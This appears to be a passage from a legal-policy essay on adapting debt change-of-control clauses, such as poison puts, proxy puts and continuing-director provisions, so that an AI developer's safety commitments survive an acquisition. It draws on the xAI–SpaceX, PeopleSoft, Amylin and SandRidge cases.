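xAI's lenders were repaid anyway. On March 2, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that X and xAI would pay off about $17.5 billion in full. SpaceX's filing shows that the money came from a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term borrowing. The old debt had cost as much as 12.5% a year and the new loan cost 4.58%, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*, which estimates that this cut the annual interest bill roughly in half, to $900 million. In June SpaceX sought up to $25 billion from its first investment-grade bond sale to refinance the bridge loan. Investors placed $89 billion of orders, as Stanciuc (2026), in *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*, reported.

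The exemption did xAI's bondholders no obvious harm. Their 12.5% bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar before news of the deal to 113.5 cents two days after it closed, because SpaceX was in better financial health than xAI. For the same reason, a double trigger would probably not have been activated.

A richer owner is not necessarily more careful, so a safety clause can't rely on the same good result. Refinancing would also threaten it. If xAI's safety commitments had been covenants in its loans, SpaceX could have ended them within about a month by repaying the lenders. Such commitments need to be in a contract that the buyer can't end by repaying a debt.

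The speed of the deal matters too. Reuters had reported the talks the week before, but SpaceX announced the purchase on the day it took effect. An obligation that began at closing would have given outsiders no time to prepare or object. The 21-day notice in OpenAI's memorandum handles this better because it must come before the nonprofit consents.

### Founders and their other companies

Permitted-holder exemptions make sense in debt because a lender that was willing to lend to a founder's company has little reason to demand repayment when the founder moves it from one holding company to another. For AI safety, such a move can matter a great deal because the founder's other company may have its own board, a product that needs the model on a tight deadline, or government customers who want different limits on its use.

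The acquiring company may also be free of the developer's promises. Reuters reported that xAI's debts, legal liabilities and contracts stayed with xAI, separate from its new parent, SpaceX. A safety contract signed only by xAI would likewise bind only xAI. SpaceX could hire xAI's researchers, train the next model itself and leave the subsidiary to honour promises about the old one. SpaceX's bridge lenders protected themselves against a similar problem by getting guarantees from three subsidiaries, including X.AI LLC, but a safety clause needs a promise from the parent. The simplest fix is to exempt a founder's purchase only if the acquiring company signs the safety commitments before closing.

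The definition of a permitted holder should also be narrow. "Affiliates" can cover companies that don't exist when the parties sign. Even a named company can change. A clause that exempted the company through which Anthropic's co-founders hold their special shares might still exempt it after all but one of them had left. A safer clause would name the individuals and end the exemption once most of them had left.

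### Taking the models and the staff

A large technology company can get most of what it wants from an AI developer without buying it. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive of Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and some of its researchers, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The deal was reportedly worth about $2.4 billion, but Google bought no shares. A few days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained of the company.

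Google's part of that deal would probably not have set off any of the usual triggers. Windsurf's shareholders kept their votes, and the company didn't merge and still owned its technology. One of UV's indentures covered any "sale, lease, transfer or other disposition" of its property, and a licence resembles a lease. But a non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to use the technology and license it again, so it would be hard to argue that Windsurf had disposed of substantially all its assets. Cognition's purchase would have counted as a change of control, but by then Google had already hired the people it wanted.

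One fix is to make a mass departure a trigger, for example if a third of the research staff join the same employer within six months. But the new duty would then fall on the developer they left, which might have little work left that requires caution. The clause also couldn't stop people from leaving, because California, where many of them work, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

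Restricting the licence would probably do more. The developer would promise to give copies of its model weights only to recipients that first accepted the same safety duties. A licence is a convenient way to pay for such a deal, so the buyer would have a strong reason to agree. The restriction would need an exception for ordinary cloud hosting, where a provider stores the weights so that customers can use the model, and it couldn't cover the knowledge that researchers took with them. Anthropic was under a weaker version of this restriction, at least until its public offering, because it had to notify its trust before a model transfer.

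### Triggers, gaps and repairs

The numbers in the last column are starting points for negotiation, since AI safety clauses have no market standard yet.

| Usual term | What it can miss | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase of more than half the votes | Special shares that carry control of the board but few other votes | Add the power to elect or remove most directors |
| Merger that leaves the old shareholders in a minority | A last-minute change in the share count, as at Petrohawk | Raise the threshold to 60% and disregard shares redeemed or issued in the previous year |
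| Merger by the developer itself | A merger at its holding company, as apparently happened at xAI | Cover every direct and indirect parent |
| Sale of substantially all assets | Separate sales, or the sale of a valuable model with little book value | Add up sales over 24 months and name the model weights |
| Replacement of most directors | New directors whom the old board approves | Count all changes within 12 months, or let an outsider give the approval |
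| Sale plus a downgrade | A decline in safety that takes a year to show | Start the duty at the sale and let a good outside evaluation end it |
| Exemption for permitted holders | A sale to the founder's other company | Require the new parent to sign the commitments first |
| Obligation that begins at closing | A deal that closes on the day of its announcement | Require notice before the developer agrees to the deal |
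| No term for licensing and hiring | A deal like Google's with Windsurf | Bar transfers of weights to anyone who hasn't accepted the safety duties |

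## Choosing what must be done, and who can enforce or waive it

After a change of control, a company usually has to offer to buy back its bonds at 101% of their face value, plus any interest it owes. A bank loan usually goes into default, which lets the lenders demand immediate repayment. Lenders want money, so either remedy suits them, and they will waive it for a large enough fee. A safety clause needs a remedy that keeps the safety work going, and an enforcer that the new owner can't pay to waive it.

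### What a put at 101 is worth

A typical indenture gives the company about 30 days after the change of control to send out its offer, and bondholders then have a month or two to accept. Each holder decides alone, and has a reason to accept only if the bonds would otherwise be worth less than 101 cents on the dollar. Suppose a company has $1 billion of these notes and every holder takes the better price:

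| Price without the put | Market value | Holders' gain from selling at 101 | Cash the company needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | $800 million | $210 million | $1.01 billion |
| 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1.01 billion |
| 107 | $1.07 billion | None (selling would cost them $60 million) | None |

When the debt trades at 80, the put is a real obstacle to a takeover, because the buyer must find $1.01 billion to retire debt worth $800 million. At 100, the holders gain very little from the put, but the buyer still needs a backup loan in case they all accept. At 107, the put has practically no effect.

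xAI's $3 billion of 12.5% notes were probably in that last position when SpaceX bought the company. xAI sold them privately, and Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*, a summary by a law firm that worked on the sale, gives their size, interest rate and 2030 maturity but no put price. If it was the usual 101, holders who used the put would have lost $180 million at the price of 107 that Reuters reported from before the deal, and $375 million at the 113.5 the notes reached afterwards. So keeping the deal from counting as a change of control probably saved xAI little on these notes. It would have mattered more for xAI's loans, if they had the usual default clause.

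The noteholders did better by waiting. A company that repays its debt early usually has to compensate investors for the interest they expected to earn. Q101.9 FM reported that the notes rose to about 117 when news came out that xAI planned to repay them early.

After a loan default, by contrast, lenders who hold a majority of the loan can usually demand the whole balance, so a company that owes $1 billion would have to repay all of it, whatever the loan's market price. Its other debts may then go into default too. Lenders seldom want to bankrupt a borrower that can pay its interest, so they mostly use a default to bargain for a fee, a higher rate or tighter terms.

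Neither remedy would do much for AI safety. A rich buyer can make the put worthless, as xAI's notes show. A default that bankrupted the developer could even make safety worse, because creditors might sell the developer's models to the highest bidder.

### Payments, tests, licences and pauses

A payment is the simplest consequence to write into a safety clause. But a fixed sum due on the sale only adds to the price, and the buyer could pay it and still drop the safety measures. A $100 million payment would have been 0.04% of the $250 billion at which SpaceX's deal valued xAI.

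A payment due only if the buyer drops a safety measure gives the buyer a reason to keep it, provided the sum is large enough. Suppose a set of tests costs $50 million and delays a release by a month, which costs the developer another $200 million in sales. A buyer facing a $100 million payment would skip the tests and save $150 million overall. The payment would have to exceed $250 million to change that decision, and a court might refuse to enforce a sum chosen to deter the buyer.

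A duty to keep testing and reporting is closer to what the drafter wants. It adds little burden for a careful buyer, who would run the tests anyway. The contract should specify which models the duty covers, which dangers the tests must look for, who runs them, and what must happen after a bad result. Without that last term, a buyer could publish an alarming report and still release the model. The tests also need updating, since advances in models can make a test outdated within a year.

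Making loss of a licence the penalty requires more preparation, because an outside foundation would first have to own something the developer needs, such as the rights to its model weights, and license it on condition that the safety work continues. If a buyer broke the condition, the foundation could end the licence and sue to stop further use. Few developers would transfer their most valuable asset to someone else, though. A buyer might also bet that the foundation would never end the licence for a model that hospitals and banks relied on. A threat to end only the right to train new models from the old one would be more believable.

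A pause bars the buyer from releasing new models, or from training very large ones, until it meets a condition. It protects the public while the parties argue, and the cost of delay gives the buyer a strong reason to cooperate. But an open-ended pause could drive away the staff who do the safety work, and a badly drafted one could block urgent security fixes. A pause would also make the company much harder to sell, so shareholders are likely to challenge it.

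These consequences work better together. A commitment could make testing the main obligation, bar the release of any model that hasn't been tested, and require a payment for breaches discovered too late to prevent.

### Penalties and court orders

US courts let parties to a contract set the damages for a breach in advance, but they won't enforce a sum meant to punish. They generally ask whether the loss was hard to estimate and whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of it. Delaware's Supreme Court applied that test in *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997), where a shareholder challenged the $550 million fee that Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, might owe if its merger with NYNEX fell through. The court upheld the fee, which was about 2% of Bell Atlantic's market value.

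The loss from a skipped safety test is certainly hard to estimate, but what would count as a reasonable forecast is less clear, because most of the harm would fall on the public, while the party that signed the contract might lose nothing. A safer contract would tie the payment to a measurable cost, such as what an outside evaluator would charge to run the missing tests. The amount should also vary with the breach, because courts are suspicious of a contract that sets the same large sum for a late report as for the release of an untested model.

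The penalty rule generally applies only to payments for a breach. It rarely affects a poison put, because the company is paying to buy back its bonds. A drafter could try to avoid the rule by letting the buyer choose between running the tests and paying a fee, but courts sometimes treat such a fee as a payment for breach despite its label. Even if the approach worked, it would have a serious drawback, because the buyer would have a contractual right to skip the tests.

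The alternative is to ask a court to order the buyer to do what the contract requires. Courts treat such orders as the exception, and the claimant has to show that money would be an inadequate substitute and that the duty is clear enough to enforce. Delaware judges do make these orders in large deals. In 2001 Strine, who later decided the Petrohawk case, ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meatpacker IBP.

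There is a good case that money cannot substitute for performing a safety duty, since no payment can recall model weights once strangers have copied them. Delaware courts also give weight to a clause in which the parties agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm. The bigger difficulty is defining the duty clearly enough to enforce. A judge could hardly enforce a promise to "develop AI responsibly", but could enforce a promise to give a named evaluator access to each new model 30 days before its release.

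Judges are also reluctant to supervise technical work that goes on for years. They can more easily forbid a release until the evaluator delivers its report, because they then only have to check whether the report exists. So a pause may be the easiest consequence to enforce, even though it looks like the harshest. The enforcer could also ask for a temporary order before trial, but it would have to show that it was likely to win and that a ruling after trial would come too late to prevent the harm.

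### PeopleSoft's promise to its customers

The nearest business precedent for a duty like this comes from Oracle's hostile bid for PeopleSoft, a smaller rival whose software large organisations used to manage staff and accounts. In June 2003 Oracle offered $16 a share, or about $5 billion, and talked of discontinuing PeopleSoft's products. *Extreme Takeover* (Beck, 2005) explains that this threatened PeopleSoft's sales even if the bid failed, because customers depended on technical support that often cost more than the software itself, and several influential analysts told them to delay their orders.

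PeopleSoft responded with a "customer assurance program", a new term in its sales contracts. News reports often called it a refund, but it was more generous than that. According to PeopleSoft, a customer would generally receive two to five times the fees in its contract and would keep the software. Under the first version, the payment depended on three conditions:

- Another company took over PeopleSoft within a year of the contract.
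- Within two years of the contract, the new owner ended normal support, sales to new customers or updates, or announced that it would.
- The customer had kept up its support subscription and claimed the money in writing by the end of 2005.

Like a super poison put, the programme had a double trigger, but its second trigger was the conduct that customers feared. A buyer that looked after the products would owe nothing. The programme is therefore a better model for a safety clause than a bond put, which a buyer can set off without mistreating anyone.

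PeopleSoft rewrote the terms several times. A version from September 2003 also covered a buyer that spent less on updates and support than PeopleSoft had in the previous 12 months. A spending floor is easy to audit, but in a safety clause it would reward expensive tests over good ones. The version used from November applied only if the buyer had actually cut support, and an announcement was no longer enough. That change would weaken an AI safety clause, because an announcement gives an enforcer time to act before the damage.

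The September version also counted replacing most directors as an acquisition. Beck reports that Andrew Bogen, the company's outside lawyer, was astounded that executives had made the change without the board's approval. Bogen feared that a Delaware court would see it as an improper takeover defence. PeopleSoft corrected the wording within weeks, but by then 175 customers had signed, and it sent a clarifying letter to only about 144 of them. PeopleSoft denied that a new board alone could trigger the payments, but conceded that new directors might avoid some product decisions for fear of triggering them.

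The sums grew quickly. PeopleSoft put its maximum liability at $1.56 billion at the end of 2003, almost three times its licence revenue for the year. CRN's *J.D. Edwards Costs Drag Down PeopleSoft's Quarterly Earnings* reported about $2 billion a few months later, and Beck gives $2.5 billion by the October 2004 trial. This last figure was about a quarter of the $10.3 billion Oracle eventually agreed to pay.

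Oracle sued in the Court of Chancery within two weeks of its bid. *Oracle chokes on PeopleSoft's poison pill* (The Register, 2003) quotes a later filing in which Oracle warned that the programme might force it to abandon the bid. According to Tech Monitor, opponents also argued that the programme was more damaging than a poison pill, the standard defence in which a company threatens to issue large numbers of cheap shares. PeopleSoft's board could not take back rights that customers already held, whereas a board can withdraw a pill. PeopleSoft replied that the programme kept customers buying, which preserved the company's value for any owner.

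Subramanian (2007), in *The Emerging Problem of Embedded Defenses*, points out that courts normally leave ordinary business contracts to directors but examine takeover defences closely, and a contract like PeopleSoft's is both. Arlen (2006), in *Regulating Post-Bid Embedded Defenses*, argues against requiring shareholder consent for every defensive step after a hostile bid, because the bid can scare off customers before shareholders can vote. An AI developer could make the same argument if a bid led its safety researchers or government customers to leave. The argument would be more convincing if the developer had made the promise before any bidder appeared.

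The court never ruled on the programme. PeopleSoft settled with its shareholders in 2004, agreeing that any renewed version would apply only to a purchase by Oracle, as Tech Monitor reported, but Strine declined to approve the settlement that November. He had heard the main trial in October, during which PeopleSoft's board amended the programme and extended it to the end of the year, according to PeopleSoft's *Amendment No. 39 to Schedule 14D-9* (2004). He set final argument for December 15, according to PeopleSoft's *Amendment No. 49 to Schedule 14D-9* (2004), but PeopleSoft and Oracle signed a merger agreement at $26.50 a share on December 12.

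It is hard to tell how much the programme achieved. Oracle paid 66% more than its first offer, but PeopleSoft also had a poison pill, and the US government had sued to block the deal on competition grounds. In January 2005 Oracle promised to support PeopleSoft's products until at least 2013, as customers wanted. But it also had a financial reason to do so, because services such as support and consulting had brought in 76% of PeopleSoft's revenue in 2003.

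It also remained unclear whether the payments were penalties. A customer could have argued that replacing a payroll system costs several times the licence fee. Oracle could have answered that some versions set the same payment for a delayed update as for abandoning the product. The payments could also have led a customer to hope that Oracle would break the promise, because a customer that had paid $1 million in fees might collect several million and keep using the software. Any payment under a safety clause should therefore go to someone other than the enforcer, perhaps to a fund for independent testing.

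### How lenders give up their rights

Each PeopleSoft customer held a separate right, whereas bondholders mostly act together. Their trustee can sue for all of them, as the trustees in the Petrohawk and Foresight cases did. An individual holder usually can't sue over a broken covenant unless holders of at least 25% of the bonds have asked the trustee to act, offered to cover its costs and waited, often for 60 days, without result. This prevents many small lawsuits, but it also means that a covenant may go unenforced if most holders don't care about it, since trustees earn modest fees and seldom start an expensive case without being asked.

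A majority of bondholders can usually change or waive the put before a change of control. After that, many indentures require the consent of each holder who would lose a payment. A buyer that wants to avoid the put will therefore ask for consent early and offer a fee.

Suppose $1 billion of notes would trade at 99 cents on the dollar after the deal if they had no put. Selling them back at 101 would gain the holders $20 million. If the buyer instead pays $25 million for a waiver, holders end up with notes and cash worth 101.5, more than the put would give them, and the buyer avoids having to raise $1.01 billion. The waiver also binds holders who voted against it.

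In a bank loan, lenders holding more than half of the debt can usually waive a change-of-control default, as Amylin's banks did during its 2009 proxy contest. Cutting the interest or principal normally requires the consent of every affected lender.

These rules suit people who want the same thing and differ only over its price, but they would work badly for a safety clause. If 100 customers held a right to safety testing and a majority could waive it, the buyer would need to win over only the 51 who cared least. But if each of the 100 could block a release, any one of them could demand a huge payment for its consent. It would be better to give the right to one or two holders chosen for the purpose.

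### Who would refuse the buyer's money

PeopleSoft's example makes customers the obvious candidates to enforce the commitment, but their interests fit AI safety less well. PeopleSoft's customers would have suffered directly from a loss of support, whereas if an AI model helped someone attack a city's water supply, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. A business customer might happily give up a testing right for a discount or earlier access to the next model.

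A rival developer would have the expertise to spot a breach and a strong incentive to report it. But it would also want to stop safe releases, and a contract that let competitors halt each other's products would raise antitrust problems. Insurers are more promising because they lose money when accidents happen. But they care only about the losses they cover, up to the policy's cap, and the buyer can change insurers. Employees would often know about a breach first, but the new owner controls their pay. Instead of making them enforcers, the contract could protect their right to report a breach to whoever enforces the contract.

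The public has the most at stake, but members of the public probably couldn't sue. Courts let an outsider who would benefit from a contract enforce it only if the parties meant to give the outsider that right. A contract can name the outsider as a third-party beneficiary. It should also bar changes without the beneficiary's consent, because otherwise the original parties can usually cancel the right until the beneficiary has relied on it or sued. A simpler option is for the enforcer to sign the contract as a party. The enforcer should then give something in return, such as evaluation work, because US courts generally don't enforce a promise made for nothing.

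An attorney general can't personally take a fee for waiving safety terms, but might still do so in exchange for jobs in the state, as California's could with OpenAI.

The best primary enforcer is probably a small nonprofit whose only purpose is to enforce the agreement. Suppose a charity had the broad mission of making AI safe, and a buyer offered it $500 million for safety research in exchange for waiving the testing duty. Its directors might sincerely conclude that the money would do more good than the duty, and they could be right. They would find the trade much harder to justify if the charity's only purpose were to see that the developer kept its promises. The state attorney general would supervise the nonprofit as a charity and could sue directors who gave up enforcement for money.

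The nonprofit also has to be independent of the developer and the buyer. Its directors should not sit on the developer's board, and they should agree not to work for the buyer for some years afterwards. At OpenAI, by contrast, many directors may serve on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. The nonprofit should accept no money from the developer or the buyer beyond a budget fixed in advance.

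That budget needs to be large and funded before any sale, since a deal can close as suddenly as xAI's did. Beck reports that PeopleSoft spent $46.2 million in 2003 on lawyers, bankers and other advisers in its fight with Oracle. An enforcer wouldn't need that much, but a buyer could outlast one that had only a few hundred thousand dollars. The nonprofit would also depend heavily on court orders, because it would rarely have a financial loss for which to claim damages.

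Someone must still be able to waive the duty to run a test, since running tests that no longer detect anything wastes time. The nonprofit could approve a replacement test by itself if an outside evaluator confirmed in writing that the new test was at least as demanding. To end the duty, it would have to publish its reasons, wait 30 days and get the attorney general's written consent. Bond contracts often require a company that pays for consents to offer the same fee to every holder who agrees. A safety contract should forbid such payments and void any waiver obtained through one.

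## When a new board majority is the trigger: Amylin and SandRidge

An enforcer can sue a new owner that breaks a safety contract, but shareholders may also sue, arguing that directors signed or used the contract to protect their own jobs. That argument is easiest to make when replacing most of the directors triggers the contract, because shareholders do that by voting. Delaware's Court of Chancery dealt with such triggers in two debt cases, Amylin in 2009 and SandRidge in 2013. In both, the company's notes let the board prevent the trigger by approving the new directors, and much of the argument was about how the board should use that power.

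### Amylin's $915 million problem

Amylin Pharmaceuticals, a San Diego company that developed diabetes and obesity drugs, had two debts with continuing-director clauses. In June 2007 it issued $575 million of notes that holders could sell back at face value if continuing directors ceased to be a majority of the board. That December it arranged a $125 million bank loan, with another $15 million available to draw. A similar change in the board would put the loan into default.

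In January 2009 two shareholders each nominated five candidates for Amylin's 12-member board. Carl Icahn's funds owned about 8.8% of the company and Eastbourne Capital Management owned 12.5%. Neither slate alone was large enough to trigger the clauses. But if six of the ten candidates won, continuing directors would hold only six of the 12 seats, one short of a majority.

According to Lamb (2009) in *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, both debts might fall due at once and put another $200 million of notes into default, for a total of up to $915 million. Amylin had about $817 million in cash and short-term investments. The noteholders would have had a strong incentive to demand repayment. The 2007 notes were priced at about 55 cents on the dollar, according to Noble (2010) in *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Bradbury*, so holders of the full $575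 million would have gained roughly $259 million by selling them back at face value.

Amylin's board believed it could approve the rival candidates for the purposes of the notes, but the noteholders' trustee refused to confirm this. A pension fund for San Antonio's police and firefighters, which owned Amylin shares, sued in March. Amylin then brought its own claim against the trustee.

### Approving candidates while opposing them

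The trustee argued that approving candidates meant endorsing them, so Amylin's directors could not approve candidates they were urging shareholders to vote against. Amylin relied on a dictionary definition of "approve", "to give formal sanction", which would let the board accept the candidates for the purposes of the contract and still campaign for its own.

Lamb agreed with Amylin, mainly because of how the two debt contracts compared. The loan's clause covered only the previous 24 months, but it barred the board from approving anyone who first joined because of a proxy contest. The notes' clause had no such bar. It also had no time limit, so a director the board had not approved would count towards the trigger for the life of the notes. If "approve" meant "endorse", several contested elections years apart could together set off the put. The notes would then restrict shareholders more than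 the loan did, even though the loan had the harsher wording.

The negotiations supported the same reading. Amylin's lawyers had asked Bank of America, which arranged the loan, to adopt the notes' wording, but the bank insisted on its own standard form. Lamb inferred that the bank considered the notes' clause looser. He also followed the rule that courts read indentures strictly and leave a company free to do whatever the contract doesn't expressly forbid.

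He then warned about clauses that a board could not switch off for candidates it opposed, which is what the trustee's reading would have produced. Such a clause would have an "eviscerating effect on the stockholder franchise", meaning the shareholders' right to choose directors. A court would want evidence that the board believed in good faith that it was getting "extraordinarily valuable economic benefits" in return, and would also have to consider whether the clause was unenforceable because it violated public policy.

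This passage is comment rather than holding, because Lamb had just decided that Amylin's notes contained no such clause. It still worried lawyers. The following week, *Court Decision Questions Continuing Director Provisions in Financing Agreements*, from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, advised that some existing clauses might be invalid. The warning was reasonable, though Lamb had not struck down any such clause.

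### Had the board approved them properly?

Amylin still owed its noteholders the implied duty of good faith, which MetLife had relied on against RJR. Lamb held that the board could approve the candidates if it decided in good faith that electing them "would not be materially adverse" to the company or its shareholders. He couldn't tell whether Amylin's directors had done so, because nobody had given the court minutes or resolutions showing how they decided.

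In its campaign letters, the board had told shareholders that Icahn and Eastbourne didn't understand the business and could derail the launch of an important diabetes drug. If the directors believed that, they should not have approved the candidates. Lamb was willing to treat the letters as election "puffery", but the timing of the approval troubled him more. The board did not act on a March 9 request and agreed to approve the candidates only on April 13, in a settlement in which the pension fund gave up its claims of disloyalty and any claim for damages. Lamb did not find that the directors had acted to protect their own money, but he couldn't rule it out.

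The question had also become less urgent. Around the time of the trial, Eastbourne cut its slate to three and Icahn cut his to two, so the election could no longer produce a new majority. Lamb left the question undecided. Shareholders then elected two of the five nominees and voted out Amylin's chairman and lead director, according to Goodwin Procter's *San Antonio Decision Instructive for Boards on Impinging Shareholder Franchise* (2009). The board approved the two new directors that November.

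A board with a similar power under a safety contract should therefore record why it approved or rejected each candidate. It should make these decisions separately from its campaign, and especially from any deal that protects the directors from being sued.

### One clause in 98 pages

The pension fund also claimed that Amylin's directors breached their duty of care by agreeing to the notes without knowing about the continuing-director clause. A committee of the board had negotiated the terms with help from managers, bankers and experienced lawyers. Before approving the notes, the committee asked the lawyers whether any terms were "unusual or not customary". They said no, and nobody mentioned the clause. The company's chief executive and finance chief admitted that they first learned of it in February 2009.

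Lamb ruled for the directors. To show a breach of the duty of care, the fund had to prove gross negligence, which means a substantial departure from the care a director should take. The directors had asked qualified advisers a sensible question, which was not grossly negligent, and they did not have to read and discuss every word of a 98-page indenture. But Lamb was uneasy about the outcome and urged companies' lawyers to point out any term that could affect shareholders' votes, even a customary one.

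The Delaware Supreme Court agreed with him in October 2009, in *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin Pharmaceuticals Inc*. It added in a footnote that nobody had shown that there was a "reasonably foreseeable material risk" when the directors accepted the clause. The danger appeared months later, and the financial crisis made it worse.

Some commentators feared that the court was starting to judge whether directors' decisions were wise, when the duty of care had previously concerned only how directors made them. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher (2009) disagreed in *Prediction Protection*, reading the footnote as confirming that directors don't have to predict the future. Their law firm had represented Amylin, but their reading fits the older cases they cite.

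Directors who signed an AI safety clause would get little help from either point. The clause would be unusual, so a competent lawyer would have to mention it when asked about unusual terms. Its effect on a future sale or board election would also be foreseeable, since the parties wrote it to have that effect. The directors would need to show that they had discussed this effect and had a good reason to accept it.

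### The loan clause the lenders waived

In a proxy contest, the loan's stricter clause worked as a dead-hand proxy put. The pension fund asked the court to declare the clause unenforceable. Three days before the trial, Amylin and Bank of America agreed on a waiver for the 2009 election, and enough of the other lenders soon consented, so the court never ruled on whether the clause was valid.

The lenders would receive a fee of 0.5% of the outstanding balance, or $625,000 on the full $125 million, but only if the election triggered the clause. Amylin also agreed to pay Bank of America 0.25% for seeking the other lenders' consent. Once the funds had cut their slates, the election couldn't trigger the clause, so the 0.5% fee never became due. According to Noble, before the appeal hearing the lenders waived the clause for the rest of the loan's life, at no cost to Amylin.

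One condition of the first waiver was that Amylin produce a court judgment, a court-approved settlement or an opinion from the trustee's lawyer confirming that the election would not trigger the put in the notes. This suggests the lenders were willing to accept Icahn's directors as long as the noteholders didn't take the company's cash first.

Lamb thought restrictive clauses were somewhat less worrying in bank loans than in public notes, because a company can get a waiver from its banks more easily. This reasoning creates a problem for an AI safety clause whose enforcer is meant to refuse any payment for a waiver, because the company could not easily get one. The drafter can reduce the problem by making it hard to waive the safety duty itself but easy to waive any part of the clause that responds only to a board election.

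### The bill for the lawsuit

In October 2010 Noble ordered Amylin to pay the pension fund's lawyers $2.9 million, including expenses. The lawyers had asked for $5.6 million in fees alone, and Amylin had argued that they should get nothing, or at most $375,000.

Amylin's directors had won on the duty of care, and the court had adopted Amylin's reading of the notes. But Noble found that the lawsuit had helped bring about both loan waivers and the board's approval of the two new directors. He considered the freedom to elect a new board a substantial benefit to shareholders, even if nobody could put a dollar figure on it. He acknowledged that such clauses were fairly common, so it was probably as much bad luck as anything else that Amylin had to bear the cost of the test case.

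The ruling gives lawyers a reason to bring similar cases. An AI developer that signed a safety clause could end up paying the lawyers who challenged it, even if the clause survived. Noble also thought the fund had a substantial argument that the clauses harmed shareholders directly by burdening their votes. A shareholder who sues over direct harm doesn't have to ask the board to act first or explain why asking would be pointless, as is usually required in a suit over harm to the company.

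### SandRidge's board won't decide

SandRidge Energy, an oil and gas company, first sold shares to the public in 2007 at $26. The shares reached about $68 in July 2008 and were below $6 by March 2013. TPG-Axon, a hedge fund with about 7% of the shares, complained that SandRidge had meanwhile paid its chief executive, Tom Ward, more than $150 million. It asked shareholders to replace all seven directors by written consent, without waiting for an annual meeting. It had 60 days from January 15, 2013 to collect enough consents.

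SandRidge had $4.3 billion of notes with a proxy put, which let holders sell the notes back to the company at 101% of face value if most of the board changed within two years. The put did not apply if two-thirds of the continuing directors had approved the new directors. The $4.3 billion was more than the company's market value and six times its available cash, according to *SandRidge Energy, Inc*, an account by BLB&G, the law firm that sued the board.

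In December the board warned shareholders that having to refinance so much debt would be an "extreme, risky and unnecessary financial burden". In January it repeated the warning, but also admitted that it could prevent the problem by approving TPG's candidates, and said it hadn't decided whether to do so.

Gerald Kallick, a shareholder who supported TPG, sued. On February 8, the day after the court scheduled a hearing, the board changed its position. It said noteholders were now unlikely to use the put because their notes were trading above 101, and that SandRidge could borrow enough to pay any who did. Strine (2013), in *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy, Inc.*, pointed out that the notes had been well above 101 since September, so nothing in the market explained the change. The board's own adviser, Morgan Stanley, had offered to guarantee the financing for a fee of 1%, or $43 million on the full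 amount. The board told the court the likely cost was only $17 million, because it assumed SandRidge would use $2.6 billion from a sale of oil assets to repay the rest.

At those prices the put was worth almost nothing to noteholders. It could still affect a close election, because a shareholder who read the December warning might reasonably have feared for the company's survival. Strine suspected that the board was prolonging the uncertainty because it was useful.

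A safety clause could be misused in the same way. Suppose the contract required three weeks of extra testing after a change in the board. Directors could warn shareholders that electing their rivals "might halt the release of new models", which would be true but misleading. The contract should state the consequence precisely enough for shareholders to check such a warning.

### Unocal, Blasius and Schnell

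SandRidge's board asked the court to apply the business judgment rule and accept its decision if there was any rational business reason for it. Kallick wanted a much stricter test. Delaware judges had three well-known precedents to draw on.

In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), managers moved the annual meeting earlier, which left their opponents less time to campaign. They had the legal power to change the date, but the Delaware Supreme Court stopped them because they were using that power unfairly. Under *Schnell*, directors need a proper purpose as well as a legal right.

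*Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), which arose from a hostile bid for an oil company, is the source of enhanced scrutiny. Under this standard, directors who resist a takeover must show that they investigated and honestly concluded that the company faced a threat, and that their response was reasonable in proportion to it.

The board in *Blasius v. Atlas* (1988) added two seats and filled them itself to stop a shareholder from electing a majority. The Court of Chancery held that directors who act mainly to thwart a shareholder vote need a "compelling justification", which very few can offer. Strine compared this standard to the tests that US courts apply to racial discrimination and limits on political speech.

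Kallick argued for the Blasius test because the put made it costly to vote for new directors. Strine didn't think that test fitted, because lenders might have insisted on the put for honest reasons and he couldn't say that its main purpose was to obstruct a vote. But the put plainly helped the sitting directors, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the lenders had demanded it or the managers had offered it. Under the Unocal test, the directors would have to give their reasons, and a judge could assess them. Later Delaware decisions have changed how the three tests relate to each other, but the concern about directors' motives remains.

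Strine wrote that Unocal applied both to a board's decision to sign such a contract and to its later use of the power to approve new directors. Kallick had hardly challenged the decision to sign, so the ruling concerned only the board's use of that power.

He did find some troubling evidence about the signing. The independent director who testified had been on the board when SandRidge issued the notes, but hadn't known about the put until TPG's campaign began. Strine assumed that managers had accepted the put without resistance or any input from the board. Much the same had happened at Amylin, but Amylin's notes dated from before Lamb's warning, while SandRidge had issued notes over several years starting in 2008.

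### What can justify refusing approval

SandRidge's board justified not approving TPG's candidates by saying that they lacked the right kind of oil and gas experience, that approving people it opposed would confuse shareholders, that noteholders might sue, and that future lenders might charge more.

Strine rejected all of these arguments. The board conceded that five of the seven candidates had some energy experience, and its witness had no reason to doubt their integrity. The witness first testified that approving the candidates wouldn't breach any duty to noteholders, but later in the deposition agreed that noteholders might be able to sue. The argument about future lenders also conflicted with the board's claim that banks were eager to refinance the company. Strine found no reliable evidence that lenders valued protection against a new board alone, as distinct from protection against a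 merger or a large new debt.

He would have accepted a refusal if the candidates were "known looters", lacked integrity, or had specific plans that would endanger SandRidge's ability to meet its obligations to creditors. A sincere belief that the current directors would do a better job was not enough, since nearly every board facing a challenge believes that. The board had to approve the rivals unless it could identify "a specific and substantial risk".

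This went further than the Amylin ruling, in which Lamb held that a board may approve its opponents if it honestly thinks they would do no serious harm. Strine required a board to approve them unless it has a good reason to fear such harm. He also softened Lamb's remark that directors had "absolutely no obligation" to consider noteholders' interests when deciding, taking it to mean that they should give those interests no more weight than in any other decision that affects the noteholders' rights.

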